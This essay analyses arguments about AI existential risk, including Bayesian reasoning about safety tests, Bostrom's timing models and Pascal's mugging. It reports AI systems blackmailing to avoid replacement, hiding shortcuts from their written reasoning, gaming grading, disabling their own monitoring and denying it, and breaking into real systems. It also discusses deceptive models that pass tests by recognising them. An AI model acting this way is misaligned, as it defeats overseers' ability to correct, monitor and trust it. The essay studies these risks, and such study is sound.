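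The parallel works against anyone who infers hostility just from the number of goals that would produce friendly behaviour, which is also the mistake in the strict counting argument. It works less well against the claim that friendly behaviour is weak evidence. We trust the coworker mainly because we know that very few people poison their colleagues, and we have no such experience of superintelligent AI. Selection can also weaken the evidence. If the company had fired everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be little evidence of the coworker's generosity.

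Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some observations to support their theory. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. S.K., a forum user who annotated their essay point by point, disagrees that it is human. When xAI instructed its model Grok 4 not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, the model began calling itself "MechaHitler", which almost no ordinary person would do.

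In the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher asked pessimists what would change their minds. One participant wanted to see models almost never fail at safety tasks within their abilities, which would include almost never lying in their written reasoning or deleting a user's code. The participant said that even this would probably not change their overall view, though it would make the pessimists' case seem less plausible. That position is falsifiable in principle, but current evidence can change it only a little.

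A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* defends relying on logical arguments because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This is a fair explanation of why evidence might be missing, but missing evidence does not support the conclusion, so the logical argument has to justify it on its own.

### Having only one attempt

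Yudkowsky and Soares explain the lack of decisive tests by saying that developers get only one attempt that counts. People can learn from the failures of an AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but a failure by one that is strong enough would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers therefore have to find methods that work on weaker systems and rely on them to work on a superintelligence the first time.

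Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between AI systems that people can easily switch off and systems that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when people can still notice problems and fix them. They add that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed what went wrong and corrected it.

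Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, replies that gradual progress does not remove the problem. NASA had experience with earlier probes and an excellent understanding of the physics when it launched Mars Observer in 1992, but it lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked and built up during the probe's eleven months in space, under conditions that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce. Yudkowsky adds that trusting someone with ten dollars cannot show whether they would steal a billion dollars.

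These examples show that an attempt can fail despite careful preparation. But if having only one attempt made failure likely, hardly any space probe would have worked. Viking 1, another of Yudkowsky's examples, operated on Mars for six years before a faulty software update cut off contact. His argument therefore also depends on his claims that researchers understand AI far less well than NASA understood its probes, and that moving to superintelligence is a much bigger change than moving from a laboratory into space.

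In the comments, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agrees that some attempts will be critical, but expects work on weaker systems to reduce the risk substantially. He thinks Yudkowsky has not explained why that work would help so little. The two disagree about how much we can learn from earlier tests, though neither holds that we can learn nothing.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a system is deceptive, and that a safe system passes a certain test 99% of the time while a deceptive one passes 90% of the time. The odds of deception start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each pass multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. After ten independent passes, the odds are 0.25 × 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.1, a probability of about 9%.

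If a deceptive system also passes 99% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds by 1, so our credence stays at 20% however many tests the system passes.

| How often a deceptive system passes | Credence after one pass | After ten passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 0.03% | 93% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 9% | 71% |
| 99% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Passing a safety test is therefore uninformative only if deceptive systems pass exactly as often as safe ones. Bostrom gives a good reason to expect the two rates to be close, but how close they are depends on the system and the test. Researchers can investigate that, whereas no experiment could settle whether the external world exists.

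The last column of the table also shows that a pessimist who counts passing a test as no evidence of safety can't consistently count failing it as evidence of deception. But it is consistent to treat a failure as much stronger evidence than a pass. In the middle row, one failure raises our credence from 20% to 71%, while one pass lowers it only to 18.5%.

The figure of 9% also depends on the tests being independent. Suppose that nine out of ten deceptive systems recognise every test and pass as often as safe systems do, while the tenth always fails. A deceptive system would still pass a single test about 89% of the time. But passing ten tests would rule out only the kind that always fails, and our credence that the system is deceptive would be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.80), or about 18%. Another thousand passes would not lower it. To learn more, testers would need a kind of test that the remaining deceptive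 systems might not recognise.

Even independent passes are evidence only about the system tested. Suppose its developers build a more powerful successor, and we think there is a 50% chance that the earlier results apply to it. If they do, our credence that the successor is deceptive is 9%, and if they don't, it goes back to 20%. Our overall credence should therefore be 0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 14%. Much of the dispute about having only one attempt is over how likely earlier results are to apply to the successor. Yudkowsky would put that probability far below 50%, and would also start with a credence in deception far above 20%.

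### Whether models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Their results imply that the best model, given one of each, would pick out the test about 83% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

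A model's ability to recognise tests matters because models sometimes behave differently in them. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude did so in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This comparison alone does not prove that the belief changed the behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Schoen and colleagues varied how aware models were of being tested, and found that greater awareness reduced covert misbehaviour while less awareness increased it.

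Good results on an obvious test therefore exaggerate how well a model will behave elsewhere. But these tests still revealed misbehaviour. Researchers also learned what the models believed about their situation by reading the models' written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

That source of evidence is fragile. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly going away. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

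Ordinary training had rewarded the model for leaving things out, and nothing in this account suggests that it was planning a treacherous turn. So a model can become harder to monitor even without long-term goals, and a developer who penalises visible signs of misbehaviour may bring the pass rates of safe and unsafe models closer together.

Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The first result is less reassuring the more likely the model was to recognize that it was being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses both awareness of testing and deliberate underperformance, the tactic Bostrom described in 2014.

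### Misconduct outside the laboratory

Agents have also misbehaved while doing real work. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (*Fortune*) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News) reports that the company described two more later that month, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

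Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it. Models can evidently become more reckless, as well as more careful, when they believe they are in a test.

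A patient deceiver would have avoided all of these incidents, because they alerted people while the systems were still weak enough to correct. The incidents are therefore evidence against the idea that every misaligned AI will seem harmless until it is too late. They fit the view of the alignment researcher who questioned the pessimists. He expects people to see many failures of increasing size before any catastrophe, and wrote that if catastrophe came anyway, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

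However, the incidents are not evidence that AI is safe. Testing before release did not prevent them, and companies can disclose only the misconduct they discover, so OpenAI's list would not include a system that successfully hid its behaviour.

Another participant in that discussion warns against simply driving failure rates towards zero, because researchers may mistake a lower rate for real progress. Training a model on a test until it passes may remove the cause of the failure, or it may only teach the model to pass. New tests can help developers find out which happened, as they do with overfitting, although a scheming model would try to pass those too.

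## Arguments for abandoning safety work or hurrying to superintelligence

In *AI safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that testing AI systems and fixing the faults found may make people less safe. Developers do this work because they assume it makes people safer.

They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall in the end. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, whereas a fall from much higher would kill her, so giving her the chalk would be irresponsible. Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI:

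1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.
5. So we shouldn't adopt safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Taken literally, the argument implies that we should let a disaster of that size happen early to prevent a bigger one later. They know how implausible this sounds, and they challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

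### Whether failure is certain

Suppose that without a certain safety measure, AI is sure to fail and do 10 units of damage. With the measure, there is a 40% chance that it fails later, when it is more powerful, and does 20 units. Otherwise it never fails. The expected damage with the measure is 0.4 × 20, or 8 units, so we should adopt it even though it doubles the damage if AI does fail. The measure would increase the expected damage only if the chance of the later failure were above 50%.

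Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of reply optimism. They answer that making disasters rarer is not enough, because AI then has more time to become powerful before the next one. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it can. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can be. Safety also requires more precision the closer it gets to perfect, whereas doing damage requires none. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, one temporary lapse could be disastrous.

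If there is a fixed limit on reliability, failure becomes almost certain in the long run. With a 10% chance of failure every year, the chance of getting through 50 years is only about 0.5%. But if safety work halves the risk every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance of never failing is about 81%. Human fallibility therefore makes failure certain only if the yearly risk never falls far enough and developers never stop building more powerful systems.

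In a forum discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objects that stopping is the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky propose. Halting development is more like talking the climber down while she is still four feet up than like giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues do list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support. So even if all their premises about failure were true, the argument would count only against safety measures that let AI keep getting more powerful.

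### Limiting the damage and looking past the first failure

Someone could accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation runs into the same obstacles as prevention, and that damage is harder to undo than to cause. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing in a rock, but smoothing them out would take extremely fine control.

They add that mitigation might make the timing of failures less predictable, which is bad if damage rises steeply with time. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years until the failure. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year two or year eight, the average wait is still five years, but the expected damage is (4 + 64)/2, or 34 units.

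However, they accept that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea. Handles would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so she might fall from higher up and still be hurt less. Many AI safety measures resemble handles. A monitor that cuts off an agent's access when it misbehaves may encourage developers to use more powerful agents, but it also limits what a failing agent can do. Training that only teaches a model to hide its misconduct is more like chalk, because it makes the model look ready for release without making it safer.

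Other critics, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, look beyond the first failure. Some argue that a worse failure would teach people more, or that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that institutions learn slowly, and that the benefits are speculative because an AI able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

Their own example of a terrorist gives the holists a better reply. The terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but is plainly right, because 2,000 more people survive. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case but doubt that AI is similar. The destruction of the village might prompt the town to protect itself, and an AI industry that seemed safe might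 attract more money and reach a final catastrophe sooner. They conclude that the overall effect of safety measures in such a situation is complicated.

The example shows how much the argument depends on its second premise. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues state that premise more carefully for the climber: ranking our options by the expected height of the first fall gives the same order as ranking them by how bad we expect the world to be. Anyone who accepts the equivalent claim about AI, and agrees that safety measures raise an AI's power at its first failure, has already accepted that safety measures make things worse. Another reader in the forum discussion asks whether the paper assumes its conclusion. It nearly does, because the climber's story supports the premise for chalk but not for safety measures in general.

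### Aircraft and nuclear safety

The same reasoning seems to count against aircraft maintenance. Another airliner will certainly crash one day, and larger airliners kill more people when they crash. If maintenance checklists made flying safe enough for airlines to buy larger aircraft, the checklists made the next crash worse. Yet nobody thinks airlines should give them up.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that checklists don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time, and that where they do, the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash. They would worry more about a vehicle that carried millions of people. They leave nuclear safety as an open question, because at first sight their premises don't apply to it, but they might if one accident could set off others.

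The answer about aircraft is sensible, but it depends on comparing all the benefits with all the harms, whereas the argument about AI covers only the first failure. When holists ask for the same comparison for AI, Cappelen and colleagues call it speculative. They could say that AI is different because its worst failure might kill everyone. That difference is relevant, but they would then have to show that safety measures make this outcome more likely, which does not follow from the claim that such measures delay the first failure. The argument proves too much as a general case against safety measures, but it is still a good reason to ask whether a particular measure reduces the chance of disaster or only helps developers build something more powerful.

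### The argument that delay costs lives

Another argument accepts that safety work reduces risk but holds that people will die while we wait for it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence could help cure diseases and reverse ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

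The number of people who die each day is not enough on its own to decide whether to hurry to superintelligence. Drug trials also delay treatments that might save lives, and we accept the delay because an untested drug might do more harm than good. Bostrom therefore weighs the harm of delay against the risk of launching superintelligence.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

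If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 96%, for example, the average is 0.04 × 1,400, or 56 years, although people would have only a 4% chance of surviving the launch.

The figure is so high partly because the model treats 1,400 years of life as worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Few people value life this way. As Bostrom notes, most would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. One way to represent this is to value a life by the square root of its length, which makes 1,400 years worth about six times as much as 40. The break-even risk is then 1 − √(40/1,400), or about 83%. In Bostrom's later models, which draw on studies of how people value length of life, the value of added years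 falls less sharply, and the break-even risk here would be about 90% to 95%.

Caring less about later years makes a bigger difference. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses in several models, the 40 years count as about 18 years and the 1,400 years as only about 33.

| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, every year counts equally | 97% |
| Square-root utility | 83% |
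| Each year counts 3% less | 44% |
| Square-root utility and 3% discount | 25% |
| 60 years instead of 1,400, every year counts equally | 33% |

Bostrom has since explained that 97% is only the risk below which launching superintelligence raises life expectancy on the model's assumptions, and is not meant as an acceptable level of risk. The misunderstanding is easy to make because his paper gives the figure in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

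### How long to wait

Most of Bostrom's later models calculate the best time to launch superintelligence. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by a tenth of its current value each year. If every year of life counts equally, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by just under two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life. That loss is also about two percentage points (2.5% of 81%), so it roughly cancels the gain from waiting.

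*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for the same rate of safety progress, with each row adding an assumption to the one above:

| Model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each year counts 3% less | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
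| Extra years add less and less value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Far more caution is optimal in these models than the 97% figure suggests. But if the initial risk were 50%, the optimal launch in the last model would still carry a risk of about 21%.

The models also overstate how many people would die during a short delay. They use a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now. Under the first model, a death rate of 0.75% would make it best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%, not 19%, although this threshold would rise as people aged.

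Bostrom also considers a world in which safety research speeds up once researchers can study a finished system. In one scenario, the technology is five years away and the risk is initially 50%. Safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until the system exists and much faster for the next 1.3 years. The best choice in the model is to wait those 1.3 years before launching. But if developers could skip the first five years, doing so would be better still, even though the risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20% by the paper's formulas. Bostrom's slogan for developing the system quickly and then pausing before launch is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

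The best length for a pause also depends on other risks of death. If death rates fell dramatically as soon as the system existed, the best pause in the same scenario would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3. In another model, the decision to launch depends on the results of safety tests instead of a fixed date. In one scenario, this lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. It could also let computing power accumulate, making progress more sudden when the pause ended. He is less worried about a leading developer using some of its lead to pause for extra precautions, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up.

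### Future people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explicitly counts only the interests of people who already exist. One critic objects, in the discussion of the paper, that by the same analysis earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose people in the year 1300 could have taken a potion with a 10% chance of giving them all 1,400-year lives and a 90% chance of killing everyone. It would have raised their life expectancy, but probably nobody would be alive today. The example tests the model's values, which are the same in both cases, so it doesn't matter that no such potion existed.

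We can add future people to the simple model. Suppose humanity would survive without superintelligence, and we value that survival as much as 1,400 extra years for each person now alive. Never launching is then worth 1,440 years per person and a successful launch 2,800, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 49%. If we value humanity's survival ten times as much, the break-even risk falls to about 9%.

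Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the narrow view overall, but thinks it may be part of a better one. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. His critic answers that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. The critic says almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if the people already alive lived happily.

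Another participant defends Bostrom by pointing to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is some evidence that most people give the distant future little weight, but it does not show that they give it no weight, as the model does.

### Consent and who benefits

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone at once. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences assumed in the model. He expects that most would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange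 for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

Another critic objected that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the options to inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the result cannot replace consent.

People would also disagree about when to launch superintelligence. In the version of the simple model where each year counts 3% less than the one before, someone with ten years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk up to about 76%, but someone with 60 years left only up to about 34%. A launch at 50% risk would therefore benefit the first person and harm the second. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick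 or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

The case for hurrying to superintelligence depends on who gets the benefits. In the models, a successful launch gives everyone a long and good life. One commenter fears that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude. The worst outcome in the models is zero further years of life, but technology that could extend good lives to 1,400 years could also extend terrible ones.

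Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing boldly for haste while leaving himself a "deniability clause" that lets him tell critics he was only exploring one point of view. Some readers did take Bostrom's paper as advice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised it under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

### Which premise is at fault

Bostrom notes in a footnote to his paper that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. One critic built a parallel argument from this. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 96% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, the same as if the launch had a 96% chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would think this justified a launch. The original gamble is arguably worse, because it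 would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

Bostrom replies that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. He adds that the lottery would produce very unequal results even if everyone had the same chance. Both differences may matter, but the simple model includes neither, so anyone who uses them to reject the lottery has to agree that average life expectancy is not enough to decide whether to launch superintelligence.

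The lottery parallel does not show an error in Bostrom's arithmetic. If his inputs are right, launching would raise the life expectancy of people now alive at any risk below 97%. But the conclusion that we should launch also requires the premise that we should do whatever most increases that life expectancy, and the lottery is strong evidence that this premise is false. Bostrom does not assert the premise, so the parallel shows only what his simple model leaves out. It does, however, refute the claim that the 97% figure is a sufficient reason to hurry.

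## Arguments for dismissing AI risk

People who argue for hurrying to superintelligence usually accept that it could be dangerous. Others argue that we can dismiss the danger, or the work of reducing it, without looking closely at the evidence. Their most common argument is that concern about AI is a Pascal's mugging, meaning that it rests on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

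The name comes from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument for trying to believe in God. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so even a tiny chance that God exists gives belief a higher expected value than any earthly pleasure.

A common objection to Pascal's Wager is that the same reasoning supports belief in any rival god who offers infinite rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mentions a "perverse master" who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't. If there is any chance that he exists, refusing the wager also has infinite expected value, so the calculation no longer favours belief. Many people consider this objection decisive, though Duncan disputes its ambitious version in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s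 Wager*.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, replaced the infinite reward with a finite one. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky considered assigning probabilities so that each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. An extra arrow takes only a few bits to describe, so it makes the threat slightly less probable but enormously bigger.

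Rival possibilities are a weaker defence here, because finite amounts cancel only if they are equal. Suppose paying the stranger has a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ people, and a 1% smaller chance of getting them killed. The two chances differ by one in 10²², so paying still saves 10¹⁸ lives in expectation.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal sensibly answers that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for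 one, so he hands over the wallet.

According to Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Bostrom meant the story as a *reductio ad absurdum* of standard expected-value theory. The mugging is therefore a parallel argument, and anyone who calls concern about AI a Pascal's mugging is claiming that the case for that concern relies on the same reasoning.

### Three probabilities

To judge this claim, we need to know which probability is supposed to be tiny. It could be any of these:

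- the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe
- the probability that humanity could prevent the catastrophe by trying
- the probability that one person's work will make the difference

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, dismisses the mugging objection because the probabilities of disaster that AI researchers claim are "very far from tiny". Recent views vary. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. That September, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. At the other extreme, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan wrote in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) that there is no reason at all to think a superintelligent AI would do anything except wait for instructions.

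*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) notes that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. Suppose the worried side puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and an outsider thinks that side has a one in ten chance of being right. The outsider's credence in catastrophe should then be at least 2.5%, which is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

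However, Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that even when catastrophe is likely, the case for acting depends on the probability of averting it. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic in exchange for your wallet. The high risk is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't deflect the asteroid.

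A commenter on Thornley's essay replies that people usually raise the risk when discussing what society should do, not what one person should do. In that discussion, a high risk is enough to answer the charge if society can do something about it, which the commenter thinks it can, though not with certainty. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, describes four possibilities: the problem is not real, it is fairly easy, it is almost impossible, or success depends on how hard people work and when they start. Extra effort is valuable mainly in the last case, and Wiblin thought too little research had been done to tell which case we are in.

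### One chance in a million

Suppose 10,000 researchers together reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. If they contribute equally, each reduces it by 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, each researcher saves an expected 8,000 lives, even if we ignore everyone who might be born later.

People often act on one-in-a-million odds. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that airline pilots regularly practise for engine failures, although these cause a fatal crash in fewer than one flight in a million. The essay also estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who dismissed that risk and crossed this way once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of serious injury. Similarly, if all 10,000 researchers dismissed their own contributions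 as negligible, nobody would do the work and humanity would lose the whole percentage point.

Wiblin's example gives one person a better than one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. Someone might think there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that more and earlier work could make it safe, and that a team of five could achieve 1% of that improvement. The team would have a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% per person, which is 60 in a million. But Wiblin assumed that five people would increase the world's effort by 20%, which implies that only about 25 people were doing this work at the time. An extra person in a much larger field would probably matter less.

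The percentage point is the weakest part of the illustration, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that we should trust even a one-in-a-trillion chance if it comes from a good statistical model of asteroids, whereas a made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. If the researchers' effect were a thousand times smaller, each would save eight expected lives, and many other careers could do as much good. The work might also backfire. If it had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by a percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the 8,000 expected lives would fall to 1,600. These are good objections, but they concern the evidence for particular numbers, and Wiblin asks critics to argue about those numbers instead of calling the work a Pascal's mugging.

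### Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives

A calculation that Bostrom published in 2013 fits the label much better. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes it as an example of reasoning that even committed utilitarians may find troubling. Bostrom estimates that a future civilisation could support at least 10⁵² human lives, and supposes that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct. He then considers reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". The multiplication is:

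1. The expected number of future lives is 10⁵² × 0.01, or 10⁵⁰.
2. The reduction in risk is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.
3. The expected gain is 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom gives the result as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ lives. This is too low by a factor of ten billion, as a reader noticed in *help me understand this expected value calculation*.

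The mistake makes no difference to Bostrom's conclusion, since either number is far larger than the present population. But this is also a reason for suspicion, because a guess about the reduction in risk could be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing what the calculation recommends. The illustration with 10,000 researchers is much more sensitive to evidence:

| Reduction in risk | Expected lives, counting 8 billion people now alive | Expected lives, counting 10⁵⁰ future people |
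|---|---|---|
| One in a million (10⁻⁶) | 8,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| One in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 8 | 10⁴¹ |
| Bostrom's figure (10⁻²⁰) | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 10¹⁰ |

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) uses this kind of reasoning to construct a new version of Pascal's mugging. A stranger in a pub asks for a free pint, on the grounds that an everyday action has a tiny chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Someone who thinks a large enough future justifies AI safety work, however small the work's chance of helping, has no obvious reason to refuse.

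The label "Pascal's mugging" therefore fits arguments for AI safety that would still recommend the work if its chance of success were billions of times smaller. Arguments that a law or research programme could noticeably reduce a substantial risk, or that one person could contribute a reasonable share of that reduction, are not muggings, even if they give weight to future people. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's 2009 post *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a large payoff does not make the probability small.

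Kaczmarek adds that even a very unlikely outcome need not be outlandish. He would refuse to pay a man who promised to save a quadrillion people by magic, but he would pay a warlord who promised to release medicine for millions of children if it snowed in Los Angeles in a week's time. Snow there is improbable but fits what we know about the world, whereas magic does not. AI safety work relies on ordinary means such as research and regulation, so anyone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at a few percent should treat that work more like the warlord's offer.

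Showing that an argument is a Pascal's mugging may not refute it, since some philosophers defend fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any sure good. But the argument then depends on fanaticism, which many people who worry about AI reject.

### Past predictions of doom

Another argument for dismissing AI risk is that the many past predictions of the end of the world have all been wrong. By the same reasoning, we should ignore an astronomer who has tracked a huge asteroid on a collision course with Earth. A disaster that would kill everyone can happen only once, so until it does, every prediction of it will have failed.

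A critic could reply that the astronomer has measurements, whereas people who fear AI have only arguments. This difference is relevant, but it concerns the quality of the evidence about AI, so the critic has to examine that evidence and can't dismiss the risk just because other prophets were wrong.

The explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows why specific warnings deserve attention. Earlier shuttles had all returned safely, but that was weak evidence about a launch in freezing weather. Engineers warned that the cold could make the seals on the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price reports that NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman it was about 1 in 100.

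False alarms are also worth tolerating when a missed warning would do much more harm. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. He suggests that an acceptable level of risk from AI might be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in 10 million.

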